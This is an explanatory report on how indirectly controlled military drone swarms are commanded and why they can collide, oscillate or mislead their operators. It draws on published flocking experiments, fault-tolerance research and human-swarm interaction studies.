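# Collisions, friendly fire and civilian harm from indirectly controlled military drone swarms

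## What is an indirectly controlled swarm?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate towards a common goal. Most military swarms consist of small aircraft, though navies also experiment with boats. Armed forces want to use them to search wide areas, guard convoys and borders, and overwhelm air defences with more aircraft than the defenders can shoot down. Nobody can fly fifty aircraft by hand at once, so software on each drone does most of the flying and the operator directs the group as a whole.

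Operators control swarms in very different ways. In some systems, a soldier picks the targets and software determines how to reach them. Under indirect control, the operator changes only the drones' rules, their settings, a few selected members or the surroundings, and the group's response depends on how all the members react. This matters for safety because, at least in principle, the drones' reactions to one another can cause a collision or a misdirected attack even when no order was faulty and no machine was broken.

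### Swarms, salvos and light shows

There is no agreed definition of a swarm, but the main definitions overlap. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019), a paper for a European network of disarmament think tanks, defines a swarm by its internal communication and coordination. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives a similar definition, in which several robots coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Experts disagree about the minimum size, with some accepting a swarm of two and others requiring at least forty.

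By that test, a salvo (many weapons launched together) is not a swarm. Commentators called drone raids on a Russian airbase and on Saudi oil fields "swarm attacks", but according to an undated article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the drones did not communicate or cooperate on the way. Verbruggen suggests the term "proto-swarm" for such attacks.

A drone light show usually fails the test too. Intel flew 1,218 drones for the 2018 Winter Olympics, a record at the time, and an external computer commanded every one of them. The result looked collective, but no drone adjusted its part in the display to what the others were doing. (Some show drones do keep clear of one another, which gives them a limited awareness of their neighbours without making them cooperate.)

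A group of drones that each have their own pilot is another case. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, describes a range from such a group to a self-organised collective that acts as one, and uses the word "swarm" only for the collective. Armies, companies and newspapers use the word more loosely. Observers often cannot tell when it is misused, because a scripted formation and a cooperating one can look the same from the ground. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that it is hard to tell them apart without knowing the algorithms, so a promotional video is weak evidence of a swarm.

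### Four command structures

Verbruggen distinguishes four command structures among groups that do coordinate. An invented mission, in which twelve drones have to find a missile launcher in a wooded valley, shows how they differ.

Under **central control**, one drone carries the planner. The operator sends the order to that drone, which divides the valley into strips and assigns one to each drone. When drone 7 photographs something that might be a launcher, the picture goes to the planner, which sends two more drones for a closer look. Central planners find good-enough solutions quickly, and people can work out beforehand roughly what the group will do. But planning this way takes a lot of computation, commands are slow to reach all the drones, and the search stops if the enemy shoots down the planner. Designers can reduce this last problem by having another drone take over, such as the one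 with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest, provided it has the equipment to lead. Many swarm roboticists would not call this arrangement a swarm, though people in policy debates usually do.

Under **hierarchy**, the order goes to three squad leaders. Each takes a third of the valley and divides it among three followers. Losing one leader disrupts a third of the search instead of all of it. But passing every order down through the layers causes a delay, which grows with the size of the group. One expert whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed thought hierarchy works particularly well in small groups.

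Under **consensus**, the drones divide the work among themselves without a planner. All twelve receive the whole order and auction the strips. Each drone calculates how much battery charge it would use to reach a strip and broadcasts the figure, and the drone with the lowest figure gets the strip. If a drone crashes, the others auction its strip again. The drones can also vote on whether the object in drone 7's photograph deserves the others' attention. The operator may struggle to follow this process because people cannot readily perceive the drones' local exchanges while an agreement is still forming.

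Under **emergent coordination**, nobody divides the valley into strips. Each drone follows a few local rules, such as keeping away from its neighbours, heading for ground where it sees no other drone, and turning towards any neighbour that has begun to circle. The first two rules spread the drones across the valley. When drone 7 starts circling over its find, the third rule draws in the nearest drones, whose circling draws in others. This can work without radio if each drone watches its neighbours through a camera. Emergent coordination is the hardest of the four to predict. Nobody could say in advance how many drones would end up over the launcher, and if one drone began circling a burnt-out lorry, the third rule would draw in others just as readily.

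Real designs mix these structures. Drones in a swarm might vote on what they have seen but follow a leader along their route, or they might coordinate close manoeuvres by emergence while a central planner handles the wider operation. A system's label is therefore less informative than knowing which of its decisions come from a plan and which from local reactions.

### How group behaviour emerges

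Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions among the vehicles and their surroundings and that no programmer wrote into any one vehicle. Flocking is the usual example. Computer models of bird flocks commonly give each bird three rules:

- Separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
- Alignment: match the heading and speed of nearby neighbours.
- Cohesion: steer towards the middle of the nearby group.

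Simulated birds that follow these three rules soon gather from scattered positions and travel together, although none of the rules specifies a flock, a shape or a destination. If one bird swerves to avoid a tree, alignment makes its neighbours turn, and then their neighbours, until the whole flock has turned, including the many birds that were never near the tree. If the tree is in the middle of the flock's path, separation and cohesion may split the flock and rejoin it on the far side. Drone engineers express these rules as equations that convert distances and velocities into steering commands.

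It is easy to simulate how a group will behave under given rules, but much harder to work out which rules will produce a desired group behaviour, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for doing so. Verbruggen writes that programmers instead run a long series of experiments, making small changes to the algorithms until the group does roughly what they want. Hälterlein explains that when many parts influence one another, a minor local change can have a disproportionately large effect on the behaviour of the whole, and that even in simulation one scenario can end very differently depending on the swarm's initial state.

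### Four ways to steer

An operator has four main ways to change what such a group is doing. Verbruggen takes them from a survey of research on human interaction with robot swarms.

*Switching the algorithm.* The drones carry a library of pre-programmed group behaviours, known in the military as a playbook, and the operator chooses among them. The operator in the valley might switch the group from "search" to "track". The US Naval Postgraduate School has worked on playbooks, and Verbruggen expected them to become the most common method on the battlefield. Selecting a play only starts a different set of rules on each drone, although pressing a named button feels like direct command. The name describes what the designers saw in their trials, but what the group does in use depends on where the drones are and what they meet. There may be no suitable play for a situation the designers did not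 foresee.

*Changing a parameter* means keeping the rules but changing a number in them, such as the radius of the swarm, the smallest distance between drones, or a "personality" value that affects how a drone votes. The operator sets a property of each drone and gets a property of the group, but there is no general theory for predicting the second from the first. Because the results are hard to predict, developers mostly fix these values before deployment. Limits on space and time also count as parameters. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 microdrones, someone asked for a flight plan for each drone. There were none, because the drones worked out their paths in the air. Planners had to move from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box", in the words that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote. A box of airspace limits where the drones may go but doesn't specify what they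 will do inside it, although its boundaries will affect that too.

An operator can steer a swarm through selected members, by flying one drone or sending it occasional instructions while the others react to its movements or signals. The operator influences the others only through those reactions, so a follower that has lost sight of the leader or is avoiding a neighbour will respond late or not at all. Flying the lead drone continuously also requires a fast link and constant updates on the state of the swarm.

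An operator can influence a swarm by altering its surroundings, which means changing what the drones sense or what their software treats as present, without changing the drones or their rules. A virtual "pheromone" can mark ground as already searched. A beacon signals every drone within a certain distance. A simulated predator drives the group away from an area, and a simulated attractor draws it in. The operator doesn't address any particular drone. The operator needs to understand well how the swarm is likely to respond, and the method is poorly suited to novices.

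In all four cases, a group-level order has nothing to act on, because the swarm is an abstraction, as Verbruggen puts it, and physically there are only drones. A nudge can still work well, as a simulation in *Human-guided Swarms* (2024) shows. A person with a virtual-reality controller shifted a milling swarm, changed its overall orientation and took it through a narrow gap in a wall. The drones' roll and pitch motions changed little, so the supervisor moved the group without much disturbing its internal motion.

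Experiments also suggest that the best method depends on the task and the number of drones. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) reviews studies in which operators guided simulated foraging swarms by selecting a subgroup or placing beacons. The swarms did best with no operator influence in simple environments and with selection in complex ones. Selection generally worked better than beacons, but beacons did relatively better as the swarm grew because they demanded less of the operator. A swarm also sometimes performs better if the operator waits before sending another command, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence.

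### Where current systems fall

Most of the swarms that governments and companies showed in 2025 and 2026 are near the directly commanded end of this range. The best-documented example is a live-fire demonstration at Camp Blanding, Florida, in January 2026, an early event in a Pentagon test programme named Swarm Forge. Auterion (2026), the company that supplied the software, states that one operator commanded three strike drones against three separate targets. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation, deconfliction (keeping the drones out of one another's way) and the final approach. The company contrasts this with first-person-view drones, small aircraft flown through an onboard camera, which usually need one pilot for each munition.

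Independent reporting differs on some details. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that troops launched four drones on 8 January, and that one acted as a "leader" that guided the other three to a column of inflatable tanks. Auterion's count is consistent with this if it included only the three attacking drones. Army Recognition's *Auterion Conducts First U.S. Kinetic Drone Swarm Strike Controlled by Single Operator* puts the test on 13 January, but that is the dateline of Auterion's announcement and may not be the test date. A defense official confirmed the single operator and the shared communication system but did not tell DefenseScoop whether or how the drones used artificial intelligence.

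If the account of a leader is right, the Florida drones operated as a leader and followers, and humans assigned their targets. That meets the definition of a swarm, but it differs greatly from twelve drones searching a valley by local rules. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the choice of targets emerged from interactions among the drones.

Other demonstrations have been similar but somewhat larger. *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* (Rozouvan) reports a 20-drone swarm at an exercise in Hawaii in November 2025. An operator marked four vehicles on a screen, and the drones then attacked them independently. The "hundreds" in the title comes from the chief executive's statement about what the software could support. In Munich a month later, the same software linked eight attack drones and two fixed-wing aircraft, which Auterion (2025) describes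 as "guided by human operators". *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a swarm that Sweden presented in January 2025 with a video showing ten quadcopters relaying pictures to troops on the ground.

Britain's version is about as small, a test bed of eight drones that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) gave the British Army. Soldiers have completed eight weeks of experiments with it. An army officer quoted in Dstl's announcement describes true swarms as "groups of robots that are commanded as collaborative groups". That description fits all four command structures and does not specify how much of the coordination is emergent.

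A few systems may lie closer to the emergent end. The Pentagon said that its Perdix drones, 103 of which were tested in 2016, were not individually pre-programmed and that they adapted to one another in flight. More recently, Mediafax's *Noul război*, a Romanian news report, relays Lockheed Martin's account of a defensive swarm that changes formation as an attacking swarm changes course, and that kept working when some drones briefly lost their connection. These descriptions come from the systems' owner or maker, and Hälterlein warns against taking such claims at face value.

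Evidence from today's small groups is therefore quite useful for understanding spacing, radio links and software faults, because the software already manages those. It is much less useful for predicting how a large group would behave under emergent control, where local reactions would also determine where it went and what it attacked.

### The case for decentralisation

Armed forces have practical reasons to decentralise control of their drone swarms. An enemy cannot stop a decentralised swarm by destroying one leader or one control station. The drones also settle their own spacing and division of work, so they need fewer messages from the operator, which helps when radio bandwidth is scarce and opponents jam signals. Verbruggen adds that simple drones with simple rules can be cheap enough to buy in large numbers, while most militaries can afford only a few of their most advanced weapons.

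The advantage has limits. Drones that vote or hold auctions still need to exchange messages, and an enemy can jam or falsify those too. Drones that only watch their neighbours avoid that problem, but each acts only on what it can see nearby. Cheap drones also have weaker sensors and processors, so they have a poorer view of their surroundings.

Some early advocates of swarming had reservations about full decentralisation. In a 2000 study for the RAND Corporation that helped to interest the US military in swarming, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt wrote about dispersed units of soldiers. According to Hälterlein, they argued that someone must keep "topsight", an overall view of the situation, and doubted that a real swarm force should go without central strategic control.

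Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compared control architectures on resilience, predictability, the operator's influence, speed and technical sophistication, and found that none was best on all five. They treat the choice between them as a trade-off that depends on the mission. They suggest that a commander might care most about resilience and speed in an attack meant to overwhelm air defences, while predictability may matter more than speed against soft targets.

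## Why do drones in a swarm collide?

Drones in a decentralised swarm keep apart by reacting to their neighbours' positions and velocities. This information is always slightly old and slightly wrong, and each drone needs time and space to change course. Usually the errors are small compared with the gaps between drones. Collisions become likely when the gaps are too small for the drones' speed, or when late reactions make the group oscillate. A damaged drone that keeps broadcasting can also mislead undamaged neighbours.

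### The flocking equation

Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2014), in *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots*, wrote the flocking rules as one equation for each drone's acceleration and used it to fly ten quadcopters without a central computer. Slightly simplified, it reads:

a = (u − v)/τ + D Σ (r₀ − rⱼ) nⱼ + C Σ (vⱼ − v)/rⱼ² + w

Here a is the drone's acceleration and v is its current velocity. The sum Σ is over the neighbours within radio range, indexed by j.

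- Propulsion, (u − v)/τ: this term brings the drone to u, the velocity at which it would fly if it were alone. The time τ sets how quickly it gets there.
- Separation, D Σ (r₀ − rⱼ) nⱼ: rⱼ is the distance to a neighbour and nⱼ is the direction away from it. The term applies only to neighbours closer than r₀, and it works like a spring. In the outdoor flights r₀ was 6 to 12 m, and each metre inside that distance added 1 m/s² of push, up to a cap.
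- Alignment, C Σ (vⱼ − v)/rⱼ²: this term reduces the difference between the drone's velocity and each neighbour's. Halving the distance to a neighbour quadruples the correction. (The software sets a minimum distance here, so that a position error cannot make the term explode.)
- Boundary, w: this term is zero inside the flight area and turns a drone back when it leaves. It does the work of cohesion in this flock, whose members have no direct attraction to one another. Other designs add one.

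Under indirect control, an operator can change parameters such as r₀, D, C and u. During one flight, the researchers used a hand-held remote to increase r₀ from 7 m to 17 m and then reduce it again. The drones spread out and then moved closer together without anyone telling individual drones where to go.

Drones can collide even when each one follows its rules correctly. The computer adds the terms of the equation together, so the other terms can outweigh the one that pushes a drone away from its neighbour. This becomes a problem when a large flock reaches a wall or an obstacle, because the drones at the front slow and turn while those behind are still arriving. Vásárhelyi's group later compared the effect to the pressure in a human crowd, and warned that it can bring the leading drones dangerously close together.

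One remedy is to make the push much stronger at short range, but a steep push turns small position errors into sudden jerks. It also tends to start oscillations when the drones react late, and Vásárhelyi and colleagues thought these oscillations might be the hardest part of the problem.

### How delay makes a flock oscillate

Message delay is the time between one vehicle measuring its state and another being able to act on that information. In the ten-drone flock it was typically 0.4 seconds, give or take 0.2, with occasional gaps of several seconds when the onboard computer was busy with other tasks. The drones also responded to a new target velocity with a lag of about 1.5 seconds, mainly because of their inertia, slow GPS updates and the reaction time of the basic aircraft.

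A stripped-down equation shows why lateness matters. Let v now stand for the velocity mismatch between two drones, k for the strength of the correction (its gain) and d for the delay:

dv/dt = −k v(t − d)

The mismatch fades smoothly to zero if there is no delay, but a drone with a delay of d seconds corrects the mismatch that existed d seconds ago, so it keeps correcting after the mismatch has gone. At the limit of stability, the mismatch swings steadily without growing or fading, as in v = cos(ωt). Putting this into the equation gives ω sin(ωt) = k cos(ωt − ωd), which holds at all times only if ω = k and ωd = π/2. The swings therefore grow when k × d is above π/2, or about 1.57. With a gain of 2 per second, this happens at any delay longer than about 0.79 seconds.

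With that gain and a delay of 1 second, a drone that has been flying 1 m/s faster than its neighbour for a while matches its neighbour's speed half a second after the correction starts. But it is still responding to old data, so after a full second it is 1 m/s too slow. The error peaks at 1.5 m/s too slow, then at about 2.1 m/s too fast. With a gain of 0.5 per second, the mismatch would shrink more slowly at first, but it would die away.

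Real flocks are more complicated than the equation, which delays both velocities. A real drone has its own current velocity, and only its neighbour's is old. If two drones each compare their current velocity with the other's old one, the same mathematics shows that alignment alone stays stable however long the message delay. Repulsion then becomes the main problem. When a drone that has strayed too close to a neighbour moves away again, its data still show the two as too close after they have reached the right distance. The push therefore lasts too long, and the drone leaves faster than it came. Alignment helps by slowing the drone relative to its neighbour.

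Simulations support this. *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (Virágh, Vásárhelyi and colleagues, 2013) reports simulations with message delays of up to 2 seconds. With a 1-second delay, ten drones flew in good order with the alignment term and oscillated without it. When the drones had to hover around a target, delay caused oscillations that could lead to collisions. Strengthening alignment or weakening repulsion reduced these oscillations, but strong alignment also made the flock take longer to reach its target, and at extreme settings drones starting from rest hardly moved. The same group then flew nine quadcopters for 20 minutes at 3.5 m/s. Small oscillations appeared near the edges of the flight area and quickly died out.

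The simple limit is still a useful warning, because a drone's own sluggishness delays its whole response, not just the data from its neighbour. If the 1.5-second lag of the ten-drone flock were a pure delay, the highest stable gain would be about 1 per second. Vásárhelyi and colleagues compared the resulting oscillations to the phantom traffic jams that slow human reactions cause on motorways. As part of their solution, each drone calculated the velocity it would need about a second later, which gave it time to respond.

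An operator who raises a gain to make a swarm react faster could therefore make it unstable. Jamming might also make the swarm unstable if it delays messages longer than the designers allowed for.

### How much room two drones need

Even without oscillation, two drones need enough room to detect each other and stop. Suppose they approach head-on at 10 m/s each, can brake at 5 m/s², and each have a position error of 1.5 m. These numbers are illustrative.

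| Distance needed for | 0.5 s delay | 2.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| Travel before braking starts | 10 m | 50 m |
| Braking, both drones | 20 m | 20 m |
| Position error, both drones | 3 m | 3 m |
| Total | 33 m | 73 m |

In general, the drones need a separation of 2vd + v²/b + 2e, where v is each drone's speed, d the delay, b the braking rate and e the position error. The first term grows in proportion to the delay, and the second with the square of the speed. At 20 m/s each and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the drones would need 103 m.

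The ten-drone flock flew much closer together than this. The drones kept 6 to 10 m apart at speeds up to 4 m/s, with position errors of about 2 m, and Vásárhelyi and colleagues considered this the smallest safe spacing. The formula gives roughly 19 m for two such drones meeting head-on at 4 m/s. This assumes they brake at 6 m/s², the maximum acceleration Virágh and colleagues give for the same model of quadcopter. The flock could fly closer together because neighbours were flying in nearly the same direction. If their velocities differ by only 1 m/s, the formula gives about 5.5 m.

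A tight formation is therefore safe only while the drones stay aligned. A sharp turn, a gust or several lost messages in a row can make the existing gap too small to be safe, even before the drones have moved any closer together.

The group built this relationship into its next design, described in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018), by replacing the old alignment term with one based on a braking curve. The permitted difference in velocity between two drones shrinks as they get closer. It is roughly √(2br), the speed from which a drone braking at rate b could stop within distance r. With braking at 5 m/s², the permitted difference is 10 m/s at 10 m and 5 m/s at 2.5 m.

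They tested it with 30 quadcopters at 4, 6 and 8 m/s, in flights of 10 to 15 minutes, and reported no collisions. The smallest distance between any two drones stayed between about 5 and 15 m. Nearby drones typically received only 40 to 80% of one another's radio packets. Reception was nearly perfect within 20 m, where it matters most, and long gaps became common beyond 50 m. During gaps, the software assumed a neighbour had continued at its last known velocity.

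This is good evidence that drones in a decentralised flock can keep apart in real wind and with imperfect radio. All 30 drones flew at the same height, which makes the test more demanding than some larger demonstrations, so the number of drones in the air is a poor guide to how well they can keep apart. In research at the US Naval Postgraduate School, 50 fixed-wing drones flew at different heights with no explicit collision avoidance. The Pentagon's video of its Perdix swarm also shows drones loitering at different heights, according to the 2018 study, and the Pentagon gave no public details of how they avoided one another.

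The new equation had 11 adjustable numbers, too many to tune by hand, so the researchers used a search program to try 15,000 combinations in simulation for each speed. The program scored each flock on several measures, including speed, coordination and collisions, which the researchers defined as two drones coming within 3 m of each other. The winning settings still produced occasional collisions, because a few collisions lowered the score only slightly and dense flocks scored higher for being better coordinated. Before flying, the researchers strengthened repulsion and alignment by hand and accepted a sparser, more sluggish flock. A developer under pressure to show a fast, tight formation might be less willing to do that.

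Collisions returned in simulations at a higher speed, 32 m/s (about 115 km/h), where flocks of 100 drones averaged 3.5 collisions per run with a 1-second delay. They disappeared when the delay fell below 1 second and the radio range exceeded about 240 m. The researchers did not fly real drones at that speed.

### When a small change in a setting reorganises the flock

Some parameter changes reorganise a flock altogether, whereas the changes described so far only made it somewhat tighter, slower or less stable. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* by flying ten small quadcopters near Bordeaux in April 2025, in winds of about 20 km/h. Each drone reacted only to the two neighbours that influenced it most.

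Two gains controlled those reactions. The researchers held the attraction gain, which keeps the group together, at 0.5 and raised the alignment gain from 0.025 to 0.4 in small steps, one a minute. At low alignment gain, the drones stayed together but flew in different directions, which the researchers call swarming. At high alignment gain, the drones all flew the same way, which the researchers call schooling. Physicists call this kind of switch a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

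Outdoors, the change happened at alignment gains between 0.1 and 0.2. In that range, the drones' agreement on a direction fluctuated strongly, and small disturbances had large effects. In one run, raising the gain from 0.175 to 0.2 made the drones less aligned before they recovered. An operator might reasonably conclude from the initial drop that the command had failed.

The researchers also switched the gain back and forth between 0.075 and 0.4. The drones took about 5 seconds to line up at the higher gain and about 15 seconds to fall out of line at the lower one. This is probably because a high gain forces the drones into alignment, while they lose it at a low gain only through small disturbances.

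The transition's effect on the risk of collision is less clear. Verdoucq and colleagues give no collision count, and their outdoor measurements of the closest distance between drones were too noisy to show a trend. In simulation, that distance was largest near the transition and smaller on both sides of it. But when the researchers sent an intruder drone through the simulated group, the closest distance near the transition fell sharply, while a well-aligned school opened up by about a metre to let the intruder pass. A sensitive setting therefore looks more dangerous with an outside disturbance than without one.

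In simulation, the transition occurred at gains of 0.05 to 0.075, well below the outdoor range. A designer relying on the simulation might have chosen a gain of 0.1, expecting it to be comfortably stable, but the real flock would have been at the edge of the unstable region. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to their simplified model of the drone. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a workshop report on civilian drones by Butler, Stewart and colleagues, says more generally that coordination that works in simulation may oscillate or deadlock on real vehicles.

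The transition also depended on group size. A simulated flock of twenty needed substantially stronger alignment than a flock of ten before its members all flew in the same direction. If that holds outdoors, merging two orderly groups of ten could produce a disorderly group of twenty, even if no drone's settings changed.

The experiment was only partly decentralised. Each drone had its own control program, but the commands went through a ground station. The drones also had unusually good positioning, accurate to about 10 cm. A military swarm facing jamming would probably have worse data, and its transition might occur at yet another point.

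### Partly failed drones

Advocates of swarms often argue that redundancy makes them robust, since no single drone is essential and simple drones have fewer parts that can break. The argument works well for a drone that fails completely. Once it stops broadcasting and falls out of the sky, it disappears from its neighbours' calculations, and the rest of the flock closes the gap. (It could still hit something on the way down.)

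A partly failed drone stays in those calculations. Suppose its motors can only just keep it hovering, but its radio works normally. Its neighbours receive an accurate velocity of zero, and the alignment term slows them down. With C at 20 m²/s, τ at 1 second and a flock set to fly at 4 m/s, a neighbour 5 m away would slow to about 2.2 m/s if nothing else influenced it. Other neighbours would speed it up again, but they would also slow down a little.

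A faulty position sensor is more likely to cause a crash. If a drone broadcasts a position 10 m from its true one, its neighbours avoid the broadcast position instead of the drone itself. Their separation rule works as designed but uses false information. Adding more drones doesn't help, because they receive the same false position.

Roboticists have questioned the claim that swarms are robust for two decades. Winfield and Nembrini, in *Safety in Numbers* (2006), noted that researchers often asserted it but less often supported it with analysis. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, then tested it by deliberately causing failures in a swarm whose task depended on emergent behaviour, and by modelling reliability mathematically. When robots with the worst kind of partial failure were present, the whole system's reliability fell quickly as the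 swarm grew.

Adding drones to a swarm can help when failures are complete and hurt when they are partial. Suppose each drone has a 1% chance of failing during a mission, independently of the rest. If failures are complete and the mission needs at least 90% of the drones, a swarm of ten succeeds 99.6% of the time and a swarm of a hundred almost always does. If failures are partial and a single one spoils the mission, the swarm of ten succeeds 90% of the time and the swarm of a hundred only 37%. These are invented extremes, and a real swarm would presumably fall between them, depending on how strongly its drones react to one another.

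Later work supports the distinction. Millard writes in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2016) that the complete failure of individual robots does little harm to a swarm, while partly failed robots can cause problems that extra robots cannot solve. O'Keeffe likewise writes in *Immune-Inspired Fault Diagnosis for Robot Swarms* (2019) that the main difficulty is robots that keep contributing to the group's behaviour after a partial failure. Both conclude that a swarm has to find and deal with its faulty robots during operation instead of relying on extra ones.

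This result may not apply directly to military drones. Bjerknes and Winfield deliberately chose worst-case faults, so they show that redundancy can fail, but not how often it will. One drone's errors would also spread less in a swarm whose members mostly follow separate, planned routes than in a flock whose members constantly copy one another's velocity. However, the arithmetic above assumes that drones fail independently. Drones running identical software may all fail together, and redundancy offers little protection against that.

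Many faults develop gradually, as a motor wears or a sensor drifts, though much of the earlier research dealt with sudden breakdowns. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) compared repairing gradual faults early with waiting until they disrupted the swarm. Early repair did as well or better in almost all the cases tested. The equivalent for drones in flight would be to send a deteriorating drone home, or have the others ignore its messages, while its errors are still small.

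## How can a sensible order make a swarm do the wrong thing?

A reasonable order can still produce a bad result because the outcome depends on how the drones react to the order and to one another, and the operator judges those reactions from information that is outdated and often incomplete. Timing causes much of the trouble, because a swarm still responding to one order may react to the next quite differently than a settled swarm would. Most of the evidence comes from volunteers steering simulated robots and from one large American field programme.

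### From intention to effect

In the earlier example, twelve drones are searching a wooded valley for a missile launcher. One has begun circling a burnt-out lorry, and four others have joined it. The operator wants them to resume the search and decides to raise the minimum distance between drones from 30 m to 60 m, which ought to spread them out.

To choose that order, the operator has to judge what the swarm is doing from a screen. The positions on it are a few seconds old, and a drone behind the ridge may be missing. The screen shows five drones circling but not why, so the operator could easily mistake drones reacting to one another for five separate sightings of the launcher.

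The operator also had to predict how a change to each drone would affect the group. If the rule that draws drones to a circling neighbour is still active, the five may keep circling the lorry, but further apart. The new distance also applies to the seven drones that were searching well, and may push them out of their search areas.

The message then spreads unevenly. Suppose nine drones receive it and three behind the ridge do not. If a drone set to keep 60 m from its neighbours is 45 m from one set to keep only 30 m, the first moves away and the second may follow to stay with the group.

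The drones that did receive the message add the stronger push away from their neighbours to their other rules. A drone near the edge of the permitted area may therefore cross the boundary, then turn back towards the neighbours it was avoiding.

Finally, the swarm needs time to settle after an order, and its first movements can be misleading, as they were in the flights near Bordeaux. An operator who judges the order too early will probably send another.

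### When a second order undoes the first

Neglect benevolence is the benefit of waiting between commands. An invented example shows how impatience can do harm. A swarm of twelve drones has partly split into a western and an eastern group of six, 300 m apart. When ordered to "join together", the drones take 20 seconds to agree on a meeting point, the average of their latest positions, and then fly there at 10 m/s. If no other command follows, the groups meet in the middle 35 seconds after the order.

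The operator's picture is 10 seconds old, so after 15 seconds it still shows two motionless groups. The operator repeats the order, but only the six western drones receive it and start a new round of averaging. The six eastern drones complete the first round, fly 150 m to the original meeting point and stop. When the western drones finish averaging, they are at 0 m and the others are at 150 m, so their new meeting point is at 75 m. The swarm ends up as two groups 75 m apart, although every drone has followed the last order it received.

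If all twelve had received the repeated order, it would have delayed them by only 15 seconds. But an operator who repeated it every 15 seconds would keep the groups apart indefinitely.

Waiting can also help because the movement already under way does some of the work for the next order. Suppose a swarm with a radius of 10 m is spreading out to 100 m when the operator decides that 40 m would be better. In many designs, drones move faster the further they are from their goal. If the radius closes a tenth of the remaining gap each second, it follows

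r(t) = 100 − 90e^(−0.1t)

and passes 40 m after about 4 seconds. An operator who sends the new order at that moment has the right radius at once (ignoring the drones' inertia). An operator who sends it at the start makes the drones approach 40 m slowly, and they take about 34 seconds to get within 1 m of it. Waiting 10 seconds is worse than either, because the swarm overshoots to 67 m and needs about 43 seconds in all. So the operator needs to wait for the right length of time, which takes a fairly good idea of how the swarm is moving.

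*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* formally defines the effect, proves that it exists for a class of linear systems and gives an algorithm for finding the best time to send the second command. The effect contrasts with an older concept in robotics, neglect tolerance, which is the time an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops. Under that concept, an operator can give a robot too little attention but never too much. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, attributes the difference to the time a swarm needs to stabilise after an instruction.

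### What happened when operators had to wait

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a 100 m square in search of hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together.

The participants could order the robots to stop or to take a heading. Each robot misread the heading by a random angle, then averaged its direction with its neighbours' every two seconds until the errors largely cancelled out. A third order switched on spacing rules that kept the robots from getting too close or too far apart. The researchers left these rules off by default because robots estimated their neighbours' headings by watching them move, and movements to adjust spacing would have distorted those estimates.

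Each person searched under three conditions, in random order: with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display of each robot's predicted position.

| Average per search | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Heading orders sent | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

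Delay made the participants find fewer targets and send fewer orders, but their swarms had better connectivity, meaning the robots held together better as a network. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence, because each new heading order introduced errors that the swarm needed several rounds of averaging to remove.

The evidence is suggestive but indirect. The researchers did not assign people different waiting times, and the better-connected swarms in the delay condition still found fewer targets. The spacing rules come closer to showing a sensible order doing harm. People who switched them on after most heading orders kept the swarm together and covered more ground, but their swarms strayed further from the intended direction. People who rarely used the rules had swarms that stayed closer to that direction but spread apart more and covered less ground. Both groups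 found about the same number of targets, so neither strategy was a mistake in this task, though straying off course would matter more near a border or a friendly unit.

The operators also had trouble waiting when they could act. A heading order took 20 seconds to show any effect on the delayed screen, but they waited longer than that in only 27% of cases before switching on the spacing rules.

People can get better at timing their commands. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, asked operators to choose when to tell a swarm that was forming one shape to form another. They compared the operators' timing with the calculated optimum and found that people could learn to approximate it. Displays also helped when they showed the quantities on which the robots were trying to agree. But the researchers could calculate the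 optimum because they knew the swarm's rules exactly. Wind, jamming and lost drones would shift the best moment in ways that the operator might not notice and the display might not show.

### Selecting robots or placing beacons

In *Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013), Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared two of the four control methods. Thirty-two people, mostly students, steered swarms of 50 to 200 simulated robots. The robots had to find and observe objects that appeared at random and send the information to a base. Some participants selected groups of robots and gave them a behaviour, such as "come", "stop" or "deploy". Others placed beacons that imposed a behaviour on any robot within range. After 25 minutes of training, each person completed seven five-minute missions.

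With 100 robots, selection scored 779 on average and beacons 627. A simple program that made robots wander at random and stop at whatever they found scored 847. The researchers also tested other programs, including pure random wandering, which they treated as equivalent to an operator doing nothing after launch. The table gives the share of all available information that each method collected.

| Method | Open map | Map with rooms and corridors |
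|---|---|---|
| Operator selecting groups | 49% | 35% |
| Operator placing beacons | 38% | 30% |
| Random wandering | 64% | 29% |
| Wandering, stopping at finds | 68% | 30% |
| Robots repelling one another, drawn to finds | 73% | 42% |

On the open map, the swarm did worse with the average operator than with none. Among the walls and corridors, operators did about as well as the two wandering programs. These operators were novices. Two experienced operators who had helped design the system collected 72% with selection and 55% with beacons on the open map.

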